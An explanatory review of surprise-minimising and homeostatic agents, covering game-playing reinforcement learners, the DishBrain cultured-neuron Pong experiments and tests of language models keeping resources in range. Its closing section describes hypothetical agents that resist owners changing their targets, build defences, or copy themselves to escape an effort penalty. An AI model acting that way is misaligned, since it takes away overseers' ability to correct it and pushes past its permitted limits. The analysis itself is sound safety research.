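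The agents also failed to find some solutions that would have earned more reward. On the treadmill, the reward for avoiding surprise didn't produce a good walking gait on its own. Adding ICM's reward for novelty improved the gait and kept the figure on the treadmill longer.

In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chased the agent, and a safe room lay behind doors that changed place in every episode. The agent didn't reach the room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been. It then learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later.

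This looks like the behaviour Seth and colleagues had in mind when they argued that an agent should explore now to be less surprised later. The maze results support them on one point, since searching does earn more total reward once the agent has experienced the safe room. But the results also show that an agent may never discover this if it is trained only to avoid surprise.

The bonus and the main reward can work together because the bonus compares a state with everything the agent has met in training, while the main reward compares it only with the current episode. A corridor the agent has never met in training may lead to a room that soon becomes familiar within the episode.

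Later researchers applied the idea to caution. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) had eight thirsty mice cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them. The researchers also trained simulated agents on a copy of the task. The mice reached the goal in 86% of runs and the agents in about 80%, but the mice paused near the entrance in about 28% of runs and the standard agents never did.

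Han and colleagues then added a penalty for surprise, hoping the agents would learn to wait, but the agents did not. The researchers attribute this to the penalty treating all surprising changes alike, so that it also discourages a move from danger to safety. With a different penalty, which grew when the values of the available actions varied widely, the agents waited in about 32% of runs.

This result is only moderately strong evidence against Berseth and colleagues' method. Han and colleagues measured surprise by the error in predicting the next state, which isn't the same as how unfamiliar a state is. Their formula as printed would also reward surprise, but they describe a penalty in the text, so the sign may be a misprint. Their explanation is still plausible. A mouse that waits at the entrance may be watching for the robot, and a reward for familiar states doesn't reward finding out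 where the robot is.

### Restless games and still ones

Berseth and colleagues proposed a way to measure how unstable a game is. They estimated the entropy of the states reached by random play, by the novelty-seeking agent RND and by their own agent, then added the two agents' differences from random play. A negative total means an agent can lower the entropy, relative to random play, more than it can raise it.

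| Game | RND minus random play | Surprise avoidance minus random play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The last four are Atari games. Random play already makes Tetris almost as disorderly as it can get, so RND adds little disorder, while a skilled player can make the game much more orderly. In Berzerk, RND adds a lot of disorder and a skilled player can reduce it only a little. Berseth and colleagues found no clear negative total in most Atari games and expected their method to do poorly there. Assault was an exception, where the agent hid on the left of the screen but was good at shooting the ships.

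The totals come from three seeds and obscure some differences between games. In River Raid, the agent ended up with higher entropy than random play, so it failed even at what it was trained to do. In Gravitar, it lowered entropy by more in absolute terms than in Tetris, and the total is positive only because RND could raise entropy even further. But random play has an entropy of about 168 in Gravitar and 17 in Tetris, so the agent lowered entropy by about 16% in Gravitar and 70% in Tetris. Percentages would be easier to compare across games.

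Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good score, since an agent could presumably lower the entropy of many games by staying in a corner where little happens.

### What the designers put into the state

Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of state representation strongly influences what an agent does. In Tetris, for example, avoiding surprise amounts to clearing rows because p treats each of the board's 40 squares as separately filled or empty. If an agent lets the board fill up and empty again so that every square is filled half the time, its surprise is 1 bit per square, or 40 bits a step. If it keeps everything above the bottom two rows empty, only eight squares can surprise it, and its surprise averages at most 8 bits a step.

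If p covered only the bottom row, the agent would have no reason to prefer a low stack to a high one, except that a high stack leads sooner to a defeat, which empties the row. If p recorded only how many pieces had landed, good and bad play would look the same. The policy network and the learning algorithm could be identical in all three cases.

The Doom agent similarly dodges fireballs because explosions change the picture it sees. Invulnerability is switched on, so a fireball presumably does it no lasting harm. If the designers had removed explosions from the picture, the agent would have had much less reason to dodge.

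In one experiment, Berseth and colleagues chose the Tetris agent's goal by filling its history with copies of a board they wanted, such as a checkerboard, before the episode began. The agent then placed its pieces to make that pattern, because that was now the familiar state. The history works like a set point, and normally the agent fills it in as it plays.

The designers supply the description of the state and the rules about defeat, and the game supplies constant disturbances. The agent still has to work out where to put each piece without being told, which is far more than a thermostat does and a real accomplishment of the learning algorithm. But the preference for a tidy board comes from how the designers combined the game with the description.

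### Rewards for novelty

When Berseth and colleagues began their work, most researchers who trained agents without a task rewarded them for finding something new. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for instance, reported that rewarding surprise helped agents explore efficiently on several hard benchmarks. Such rewards suit a still world, where an agent meets nothing new unless it explores, but they work badly in a noisy one. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out that noisy regions, like the television static, are a reliable source of both surprise and novelty.

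Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a simple machine. It has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose one of two modes for good:

- In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then goes blank.
- In play mode, the agent never gets that answer, but the display stays on. Each button press shows a digit of the agent's choice, in a colour that depends on a fair coin.

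The agent knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the colours. But each colour still carries 1 bit of surprise, so an agent rewarded for surprise does best to choose play mode.

A reward for rare observations has the same effect. In the version that Viteri and colleagues analyse, an observation that has already occurred N times earns 1/√(N + 1), so after 63 blank displays the next one earns 1/8. For any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every reward-maximising policy skips the inspection.

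Viteri and colleagues don't discuss an agent that avoids surprise, but it would presumably choose inspection, because the display then goes blank, and it would learn about the alarm by accident. If the display stayed on during inspection and went blank in the mode that withholds the answer, the same agent would choose the second mode and learn nothing, because neither motive depends on what there is to learn.

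Rewarding information gain works better. Viteri and colleagues prove that if only finitely many worlds are possible, and the agent considers each of them possible, a reward for the total information gained, with no discounting of the future, always favours the policy that explores better. But in their examples, some other information-gain rewards fail to do so.

### Choosing between calm and surprise

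Since each motive fails in the environments where the other works best, several researchers tried to combine them. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) sets two policies against each other. The first looks for situations that will surprise the second, and the second tries to reduce its surprise. The first policy provides the disturbances that a static environment lacks.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used a single agent that can switch between the two. Before each episode, a simple algorithm decides whether surprise will count for or against the agent. It tries both options, keeps track of how well each has done, and increasingly favours the better one. It scores an option by

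|H − H₀| / H₀

where H is the entropy of the states in the episode, and H₀ is the entropy when an agent acts at random. The random agent can't respond to what it observes, so a large difference in either direction suggests that the trained agent is controlling something.

Suppose random play has an entropy of 10, and the agent can lower it to 4 or raise it to 12. Lowering it scores 0.6 and raising it scores 0.2, so the agent will settle on avoiding surprise. If random play had an entropy of 5 instead, the scores would be 0.2 for lowering it and 1.4 for raising it, and the agent would settle on seeking surprise.

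Hugessen and colleagues tested this with five seeds per experiment. In a motionless maze, an agent that only avoided surprise stood still, while one that only sought it found the exit. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the agent that avoided surprise chased them, because each butterfly disappeared when caught, which made the scene calmer. The agent that sought surprise left them alone. The switching agent sought surprise in the maze and avoided it in Tetris, and did well at both. On a large map, it caught more than half of the butterflies.

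This agent caught butterflies when they were scarce, but when Hugessen and colleagues put many more of them on the map, it began to avoid them. Random play already catches a lot of butterflies in a crowded field, so the agent can change the entropy more by leaving them alone than by catching them. Its aim in both cases is to change the entropy, though an observer who saw it only when butterflies were scarce might think it wanted butterflies.

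Results were mixed on simplified Atari games that had not been chosen to suit the method. In Freeway, the switching agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's points, and the result in Breakout was similar. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent that plays for points produces about the same entropy as random play, so controlling entropy is no guide to playing well.

This agent doesn't retreat to an unchanging environment, which is an improvement on the two methods it builds on. But it still depends on a designer deciding that affecting entropy is worth pursuing, and on a comparison with random play that the program makes before training starts.

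### Learning first, and calm afterwards

In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, proposed to get both behaviours from a single reward, without switching. Active inference derives information seeking from the aim of reducing long-run surprise. Their method, PRIME, reverses the order and starts from information seeking. Its ideal score for an action is

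information gain − λ × noise

Noise here means surprise that learning cannot remove, and λ is a positive weight, set to 0.5. For example, if the agent expects 2 bits of surprise in an unexplored corridor and could learn to predict all of it, the corridor scores 2. A corridor full of static also has 2 bits of surprise, but all of it is noise, so it scores −1. A familiar corridor where nothing changes scores 0. The agent explores the first corridor until that corridor's score also drops to 0, and from then on it only avoids the static.

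Information seeking alone doesn't produce the preference for calm. If λ were zero, the static and the familiar corridor would both score 0, and the agent would have no preference between them. Furutanpey and Dustdar say they added the noise penalty to the usual expected free energy themselves. The formula produces both behaviours because it contains a term for each.

They tested PRIME on small versions of the maze and the butterfly field, with the same settings for both and 15 seeds. There were six butterflies, and each episode lasted 100 steps:

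| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best share of episodes reaching the maze goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| Surprise avoidance (Berseth and colleagues' method) | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Agent trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 0.93 |

The maze figures are each run's best average over 20 consecutive episodes. PRIME did reasonably well at both tasks, and the surprise-avoiding agent almost never reached the goal in the maze. But RND, a plain novelty-seeker, also did well at both, so these tests don't show that an agent needs the new reward. RND did well because the butterflies don't come back once caught, so the noise runs out during the episode and can't distract a novelty-seeker for long.

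PRIME's success also depends on how it measures novelty. The program estimates information gain by counting how often the agent has taken an action on a given square with a given number of butterflies left. With 100 squares and five actions, each new number of butterflies gives the agent 500 new combinations to try. The count leaves out where the butterflies are. Furutanpey and Dustdar reasonably argue that the agent can't learn anything from random movement. Still, this way of counting makes catching a butterfly a source of novelty, much as p made clearing a row a return to the familiar.

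The experiments did little to test the calm phase, because a safeguard suspends the noise penalty when something worth learning is nearby. The safeguard was active in 70% of training batches with the butterflies and 94% in the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave to future work a test with noise that never runs out and a direct comparison with switching agents.

PRIME's success rate in the maze fell from 0.79 at its best to 0.04 at the end of training, and the success rates of the other agents without a task reward fell too. Furutanpey and Dustdar had predicted this. Once an agent has learned a motionless maze, it has no information left to gain and no noise to avoid, so going to the exit is worth no more than standing still. They argue that the dark room problem doesn't arise for PRIME, because it has no incentive to seek out quiet places as such. That holds while PRIME has something to learn,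 but afterwards it has no reason to leave a quiet room either.

Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest using PRIME to prepare an agent for a task assigned later, in which case one can save the policy at its peak. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes changing the surroundings instead. Limited resources would make otherwise stable habits unsustainable, so an agent would still have to move after learning everything about its maze. Belikov presents this as an experiment to be run.

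## Cultured neurons, Pong and predictable feedback

The game-playing agents avoided surprise because a program rewarded them for it. Nobody can program living neurons this way, but if the free energy principle is right, they already act to keep their input predictable. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested this by connecting neurons in a dish to a version of Pong, the arcade game where a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They called the system DishBrain. Friston was one of the team, and Kagan works for Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company that developed DishBrain.

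### How the cells moved a paddle

Some dishes held about 800,000 cortical cells from mouse embryos. Others held about a million human cells, which the researchers had grown from stem cells. The cells formed a layer on a small chip with some 26,000 electrodes. The software could read 1,024 of these at once and send pulses through eight. It ran the game like this:

1. One of the eight electrodes pulses to show where the ball is relative to the paddle. The pulses speed up from 4 a second when the ball is at the far wall to 40 a second when it reaches the paddle's wall.
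2. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counts how often the cells fire in two "motor regions". More activity in one region moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down.
3. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulse together for a tenth of a second, at 100 pulses a second, and the game continues.
4. After a miss, the electrodes pulse at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. Following a four-second pause, the ball sets off in a random direction.

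Cultures rarely fire evenly across the chip, so the software also scaled the activity of both motor regions towards a common level. Otherwise the paddle would often have moved straight to one side.

Kagan and colleagues predicted that the cells would change their activity to avoid states that led to unpredictable input. Missing the ball led to unpredictable input, so if they were right, the paddle would get better at hitting the ball.

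### About one hit per rally

The main score was the average rally length, meaning the number of hits per miss. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the following fifteen:

| Group | Sessions | Hits per rally, minutes 0–5 | Hits per rally, minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells | 138 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Mouse cells | 101 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Culture medium without cells | 80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
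| Cells without information about the ball | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Simulated paddle moved by random noise | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

A paddle that moves at random scores between 0.8 and 0.9. Only the cells that received the game's signals improved significantly. In the later period, human cells scored 0.83 standard deviations higher than the medium and mouse cells 0.55 higher (Hedges' g, a standard measure of effect size). By convention, these are moderate to large effects.

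The paper's claim of "apparent learning within five minutes" refers to these averages. The cells still weren't playing Pong well after five minutes, missing about as often as they hit. The human cells also started out worse than a dish with no cells, and about half of their improvement only brought them level with it. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells controlled the paddle badly at first, or perhaps were exploring.

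Results on other measures were similar, though some differences weren't significant. Human cultures missed the first ball of a rally 54.5% of the time early on and 48.2% later, while the medium's rate rose from 50.8% to 53.0%. The share of rallies with more than three hits rose from 4.4% to 10.6% for human cells, but the later figure wasn't significantly higher than the medium's 9.3%. Mouse cells had significantly more long rallies than the medium, but not significantly fewer first-ball misses.

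The comparison with medium matters because the electrodes also pick up the system's own pulses, which could move the paddle without any cells. In pilot tests, the software did not reliably filter out these pulses. For the main experiment, Kagan and colleagues made the software ignore all readings whenever it sent a pulse.

The statistical tests treat every session as independent, although the 138 sessions with human neurons came from only 11 cultures. Sessions with the same culture are probably alike, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the tiny p-values suggest. The improvement also didn't reliably carry over from one day to the next. Cultures seemed to relearn the game each session, much as Ashby's homeostat had to search again whenever it returned to an earlier environment.

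### When a miss brings silence

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, compared the standard feedback with two alternatives. In the "silent" condition, all stimulation stopped for a while after a miss, and hits no longer produced a burst. In the "no feedback" condition, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and the game carried on.

In the later part of the session, cultures with standard feedback had rallies 43% longer than in their rest sessions, when they received no stimulation. Rallies were 21% longer than at rest in the silent condition and 8% longer with no feedback. Only the cultures with standard feedback improved significantly during a session.

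The silent condition is a rough version of the dark room. A culture that keeps missing spends much of its time without input, which is the most predictable condition possible. If the cells acted only to make their current input predictable, they should have missed as often as possible. Instead, they did slightly better than the cultures with no feedback.

Kagan and colleagues answer that a miss still creates uncertainty in the silent condition, because the ball restarts in a random direction. They add that active inference is about the surprise an agent expects from its actions, so minimising average surprise may be too simple an account. This is reasonable, but it also lets the theory explain either result. If the cultures had missed more often, one could have said that they preferred the silence.

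The silent cultures' 21% advantage may not need much explaining, since it is not far above the results of another control experiment. In that experiment, kidney cells, which don't produce electrical signals, beat their own rest sessions by 19%, and medium alone did so by 14%.

Kagan and colleagues also used the entropy of the cells' firing as a stand-in for surprise. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses. However, this entropy measures how variable the cells' activity is, whereas surprise in the theory depends on how improbable the input is under a model.

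The silent condition fits less well, because the entropy per spike after a miss was even higher than with random pulses, though the cultures learned less. The calculation might partly explain this. If cells fire in 10% of the time windows, the entropy is 0.47 bits per window, or 4.7 bits per spike. If they fire in 5%, it is 0.29 bits per window but 5.7 per spike. Cells that merely fire less when the stimulation stops would therefore score higher on this measure, even if nothing unexpected had happened.

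### Predictability, or something else about the pulses

In Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, the neuroscientist Takuya Isomura said it wasn't yet clear whether the neurons acted to create a predictable environment or responded to some other aspect of the signals. He wanted a detailed account of which stimuli make the difference.

The two signals differ in many other ways. The signal after a miss has twice the voltage of the signal after a hit and lasts forty times as long. Its pulses come less often and are scattered over the electrodes, and a pause follows. Kagan and colleagues expected the higher voltage to make cells fire whatever state they were in, which could disrupt a culture even if the pulses came in a regular pattern.

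They offer such an explanation themselves. Rapid firing can strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit may stabilise the connections that were active just before it, while the random pulses after a miss may destabilise connections. If so, a culture would keep changing while it missed and tend to retain whatever wiring produced hits.

The homeostat found stable connections in a similar way, without predicting its input or preferring one input to another. Kagan and colleagues regard changes in connections as a possible mechanism behind the free energy account, and the two are compatible. But if the mechanism alone explains the improvement, the improvement is not evidence that the cells seek predictability.

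Experimenters could test whether unpredictability drives the cultures' improvement by following each miss with a fixed pattern of stimulation that has the same voltage, duration and number of pulses as the random one. If the cultures improved just as much, unpredictability would not be the cause. Kagan and colleagues suggest two other tests: delaying the effect of the cells' activity on the game, and giving cells stimulation unconnected with it. They acknowledge that the pattern of stimulation differed between their control conditions, and describe their results as supportive but not conclusive.

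The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones found the work robust but unsurprising. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), she said that neuronal networks in the brain enable learning by changing their firing in response to input and feedback. She called the results simple but scientifically important circuit responses.

### What the experimenters built in

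The cells received only electrical pulses. The software used some pulses to represent the ball, translated some of the cells' firing into paddle movements, and followed each miss with electrical noise. The same recordings could have controlled the display of a different game.

The most important of these choices was to link misses with noise. If the free energy account is right, cells that received random pulses after hits and the regular burst after misses should have learned to dodge the ball. They would have looked hopeless at Pong, although they would have been as good at getting predictable feedback as before.

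The experimenters also chose pulses that indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is exactly the error that a regulator needs. With this signal, a device as simple as a thermostat could play well by moving the paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, provided the paddle is fast enough. But nobody had connected the sensory area to the motor regions in the right way, so the cells had to find a suitable connection, as the homeostat did when Ashby reversed one of its wires.

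Cultures did no better than the controls when activity was too uneven between the two motor regions. Kagan and colleagues had adjusted the set-up over three pilot studies. More detailed information about the ball raised the average rally from 0.78 to 0.90 hits, and in one pilot an algorithm tried six layouts for the motor regions.

The experimenters therefore supplied the game but no preference for predictable input. If neurons have that preference, it belongs to them, unlike a thermostat's setting, which a person chooses. Isomura's question is especially important because this preference is the best candidate for a goal of the cells' own.

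The choice of Pong also affected how people saw the result. Steve Potter, a neuroengineer who had worked with similar cultures for years, told Scientific American that the choice was a masterstroke because people interested in AI are so keen on anything that can play Pong.

### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Thirty scientists objected in a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They defended scientists' negative reaction as legitimate and questioned the central claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and Balci and the others commented on it and signed.

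Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary, technical sense. The peer-reviewed paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They compared this to their field's use of "surprise" for an improbable observation and "belief" for a probability distribution. They also pointed out that "intelligence" has at least 71 published definitions and that their usage fits many of them.

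They also denied trying to create media buzz. But they conceded that their introduction had left out earlier work that Balci and colleagues identified, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

The definition is clear enough to apply to other cases, and the homeostat meets it or comes very close, because it responded to pushes on its magnets and changed its own connections. Anyone who accepts the definition can therefore accept the claim about neurons without believing anything remarkable about them. Kagan told Scientific American that the cells show no signs of consciousness.

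But many readers take "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, and the title doesn't define the word. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the term because some people, including Kagan and colleagues, use it for mere responsiveness, while others use it for experiences that feel good or bad. Glossaries would help people who read the whole paper, but probably not those who see only the headline.

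The distinction also has ethical consequences. In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue that, on its creators' assumptions, DishBrain's design may risk causing artificial suffering. The system gives the neurons unpredictable input after every miss, so if such input is bad for them, it punishes them each time. But "bad" in the technical sense means only that the neurons tend to avoid the input. They would suffer only if the avoidance came with an unpleasant experience, and rally lengths are not evidence of that.

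The word "intelligence" is less misleading. Kagan defines it as the ability to collate information and apply it in adaptive behaviour in a given environment, and the cultures did this to a small extent. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a wide range of environments, so by their standard, playing one game slightly better than chance shows very little intelligence.

### A simulated culture

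Some of the same researchers later tried to explain the play through the free energy principle. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, distinguished three kinds of behaviour:

- *Reactive* behaviour brings about a set point or a predicted sensation without anticipating what will follow. A thermostat is reactive.
- *Sentient* behaviour relies on a model of what the agent will sense if it acts in various ways. They suggest that insects may be sentient in this sense.
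- *Intentional* behaviour starts from a state that the agent intends to reach and works backwards to what it should do now. Mammals may be capable of this.

This definition of sentience is more demanding than the one from 2022. A homeostat responds and adapts, but it has no model of what its actions will lead to.

The researchers included Isomura, who had doubted the original interpretation. They simulated an agent that saw the game as 30 pixels, each on or off, and got random input whenever it missed. It gradually learned that misses led to unpredictable observations and began to avoid missing. On a board 5 squares wide and 6 high, it managed rallies of up to seven hits after about a minute of simulated time. On a wider, lower board, its rallies reached four hits at most because it didn't plan far enough ahead. When the researchers gave it the goal of hitting the ball, it played fluently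 on that board within about three minutes.

Friston and colleagues suggest that the real cultures were sentient but not intentional, because they never played fluently. The simulation shows that an agent with a model of its actions can produce short rallies, but not that the cultures had such a model. Short rallies could also come from a reactive system with noisy control, or from connections that random pulses keep changing until they happen to work.

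The experimenters argue that reinforcement learning can't explain how the cultured neurons behaved, because nobody knows what such neurons find rewarding. This doesn't follow. The burst of stimulation after a hit might strengthen whatever activity came before it, which is roughly what a reward does, whether or not the experimenters thought of it as one.

They also write that the simulated behaviour "simply rests on avoiding ambiguity", meaning the unpredictability that remains even when the agent knows the state of the game. But their printed formula for expected free energy also includes how far the expected observations are from the preferred ones. So if the agent has no preference between patterns of pixels, noise and a predictable picture score the same, like the flickering dot and the black one. The agent needs something more, such as a preference for certain patterns, to have a reason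 to avoid misses.

*Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, the published version, describes the experiment more cautiously than the 2023 preprint. The preprint's abstract says that cultures "spontaneously learn to play Pong", whereas the published version says that they changed their activity to improve their play in a simplified form of the game.

### Experiments before and since

DishBrain had several forerunners. *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (2025), a review, describes cultures that learned to keep a simulated aircraft stable by controlling its pitch and roll. Potter's team reported in 2008 that cultured rat neurons could learn and show goal-directed behaviour.

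*Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* describes another early experiment, in which researchers let the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, control a mobile robot, and then changed the sensitivity of the sensors on one side. The brainstem tended to compensate for the imbalance, and the robot's behaviour changed over the long term, although the researchers had not defined a goal or added any training signal. This looks more like homeostasis than the Pong experiment does, because the compensation needed no feedback rule from the experimenters.

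*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later paper, compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning, the method behind many game-playing programs. According to the 2025 review, the neurons learned faster when training data were limited. But such programs typically need a great deal of practice, so a comparison over a short period is little guide to how well either would eventually play.

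*Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) describes a task where the software reads the cells' activity as left, forward or right. In a control without cells, performance stayed flat and far below chance, so the electronics couldn't do the task alone. The researchers also replayed the best recordings with the three actions shuffled. On average the upward trend disappeared, so the improvement depended on which activity counted as which action.

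Two details weaken this evidence. The researchers chose recordings that had gone well under the real assignment of actions, so one would expect worse results under any other. And when they swapped only left and right, some of the improvement remained, because most of the learning involved moving forward. Someone who saw only the rising score might have concluded that the cells had learned to steer.

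Other researchers have used organoids, which are three-dimensional clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells. *Organoid Brain-Machine-Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* reports goal-directed learning in cortical organoids on a simulated task called cart-pole, where a player keeps a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. The pole falls unless the player balances it, so this is another unstable environment, and the player succeeds by keeping one variable within bounds.

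These experiments extend the idea to new tasks, but they don't repeat the 2022 comparison of predictable and unpredictable feedback. Other laboratories may now find it easier to repeat, because Cortical Labs sells the CL-1. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) describes this system as, to its authors' knowledge, the first standardised and scalable platform for programmable interaction with living neurons. A laboratory with no stake in the company could use the CL-1 to compare two feedback signals that differ only in predictability.

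## Artificial agents with homeostatic goals: idle or controlling?

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its set points, whereas experimenters have to find out what cultured neurons prefer, if anything. Some AI safety researchers favour giving agents set points because they expect an agent with a reachable target to stop once it gets there. A maximiser, by contrast, always does better with more of something. The usual example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. Critics doubt that set points restrain an agent, because it may go to great lengths to make sure it stays at them.

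### Enough and too much

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that AI safety research has neglected homeostasis. Most biological needs have a range that is good enough, and going above that range does harm. An animal that never stops drinking upsets the water balance that drinking is meant to maintain. Animals also have several needs at once, and extra food doesn't make up for a lack of water.

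A simple way to build this into an agent is to give it a penalty that adds up, over all its needs,

w(T − a)²

where T is the target for a need, a is its actual level and w is its weight. Suppose food is 4 units below target, water is 1 unit below, and both weights are 1. A unit of food cuts the penalty for food from 16 to 9, while a unit of water cuts the penalty for water from 1 to 0. The agent should therefore eat first. Once both levels are on target, another unit of either would add a penalty of 1, so it should stop.

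*Research agenda for training aligned AIs using concave utility functions* proposes diminishing returns for goals with no natural upper limit, such as earning money, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before. It also warns that people's needs change, and that an agent with a fixed, unbounded reward may resist or undo attempts to correct it.

Set points alone don't remove this last problem. If an agent plans ahead with a target of 20 and its owners want to change the target to 15, every later step at 15 carries a penalty of 25 by its current target, so it still has a reason to prevent the change. The agent's loss at each step is limited, which may make it less determined but doesn't make it indifferent.

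### Starving and overeating in simple tests

Pihlakas tested agents in small grid worlds, where they had 25 squares to move around in. In one task, more food was always better. In another, the agent lost points for being too hungry or too full. Learning agents trained from scratch for about a million steps, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had one practice episode. These are some of the average scores when the layout changed between episodes:

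| Agent | More food is always better | Food has a target range |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN, a standard learning algorithm (simplest network) | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| PPO, another standard algorithm (two-layer image network) | 9.46 | −92.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

The handwritten rules show that an agent can do well at both tasks. DQN and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect at collecting unlimited food, but no better than random when they had to stay within a range. On a map that never changed, the best DQN agent improved only to −72.91.

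I suspect that some of these agents starved rather than ate too much. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75, and two other learning agents also averaged exactly −92.75 on the unchanging map. When Pihlakas added a need for water, GPT-4o mini scored −185.50, exactly twice as bad, and so did three learning agents on the unchanging map. Agents that never ate or drank would all get the same score, but agents that ate too much would be very unlikely to, because they would reach the food at different times.

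A later test did find overeating. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and asked two language models, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, to choose how much to consume at each step. Consuming raised the level, and random changes moved it up or down, lowering it slightly on average. If the level was too high, the model had to wait for it to fall. Each unit consumed earned one point. If the level was more than 10 units off target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the deviation.

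Each model played ten runs of 100 steps. With one level to control, both models mostly kept it near the target. With two independent levels, they sometimes drove one far above its target, often after managing both levels well for dozens of steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps and then started to overconsume one resource, whose level ended up 227 units too high. In another, it consumed 325 units in the second-to-last step, when the level was already more than 10,000 above a target of 100. It gained 325 points for this but lost about 110,000.

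Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising, or may copy the pattern of their own earlier answers. The second explanation seems more likely for the most extreme run, where the amounts went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, with a few interruptions later on. This looks more like continuing a number series than maximising.

We can't tell from the paper how common these failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose examples to illustrate them and didn't report overall scores. Both models were small and date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. The tests show that writing a bounded goal into an agent's instructions and rewards doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it. But they can't show whether an agent that did pursue it would try to take over its surroundings, because these small worlds contained nothing to take over.

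### Staying in balance, and for how long

In online debates about agents with homeostatic goals, critics argue that an agent that cares about staying in balance in future has an open-ended goal, because it can always do more to protect that balance. They also argue that an agent that reacts only once something has gone out of bounds won't be very capable, because capable agents bring about results that are distant in time or space.

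Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of leaving its bounds at each step, and can't recover if it does. Its chance of lasting 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Cutting the risk to 0.01% per step raises that chance to 99%. An agent that maximises its probability of survival, as Yoshida's does, therefore has a strong reason to build up reserves and remove whatever might disturb it.

The agent would even accept some danger to do this work, like an animal that leaves its burrow to fetch food. If the work carries a one-off 10% risk of failure, it is worth doing for any agent that looks at least 11 steps ahead.

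The further ahead the agent looks, the lower it will estimate its chance of survival. At a risk of 0.01% per step, its chance of lasting 10,000 steps is again 37%, so it has as much reason to reduce the risk as before. Its bounds haven't changed, and it doesn't seek more food or a higher temperature than it did at the start, but it can always increase the probability of staying within those bounds.

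The same thing can happen with a target that sounds harmless. Suppose an AI's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. After putting them there, it could guard the bin, count again in case it made a mistake, or build a wall to keep out thieves. Each of these raises the probability that there are 100 paperclips in the bin. A designer might penalise effort so that the AI doesn't pursue tiny improvements. But the AI could then, with little effort, make a copy of itself without this penalty and let the copy guard the bin.

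A defender of homeostatic goals can answer that nobody should give a powerful agent a single goal. Guarding the bin uses up time, money and electricity, and if the agent has set points for those too, it will stop when guarding uses more of them than it is worth. This helps limit the side effects that the designer thought to include, but it does less to prevent harm to things for which the agent has no set point, such as the neighbours' access to the building.

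An agent could also plan ahead but tolerate some risk, a possibility that the critics' choice between a worried agent and a weak one leaves out. Suppose it acts only when its chance of leaving the bounds in the next 100 steps is above 5%. It looks ahead, but it still stops building reserves once the risk per step falls to about 0.05%. The designer has to set both the tolerance and the time span, however. If the agent must keep the risk below 5% over 10,000 steps, it can't stop until the risk per step is about 0.0005%.

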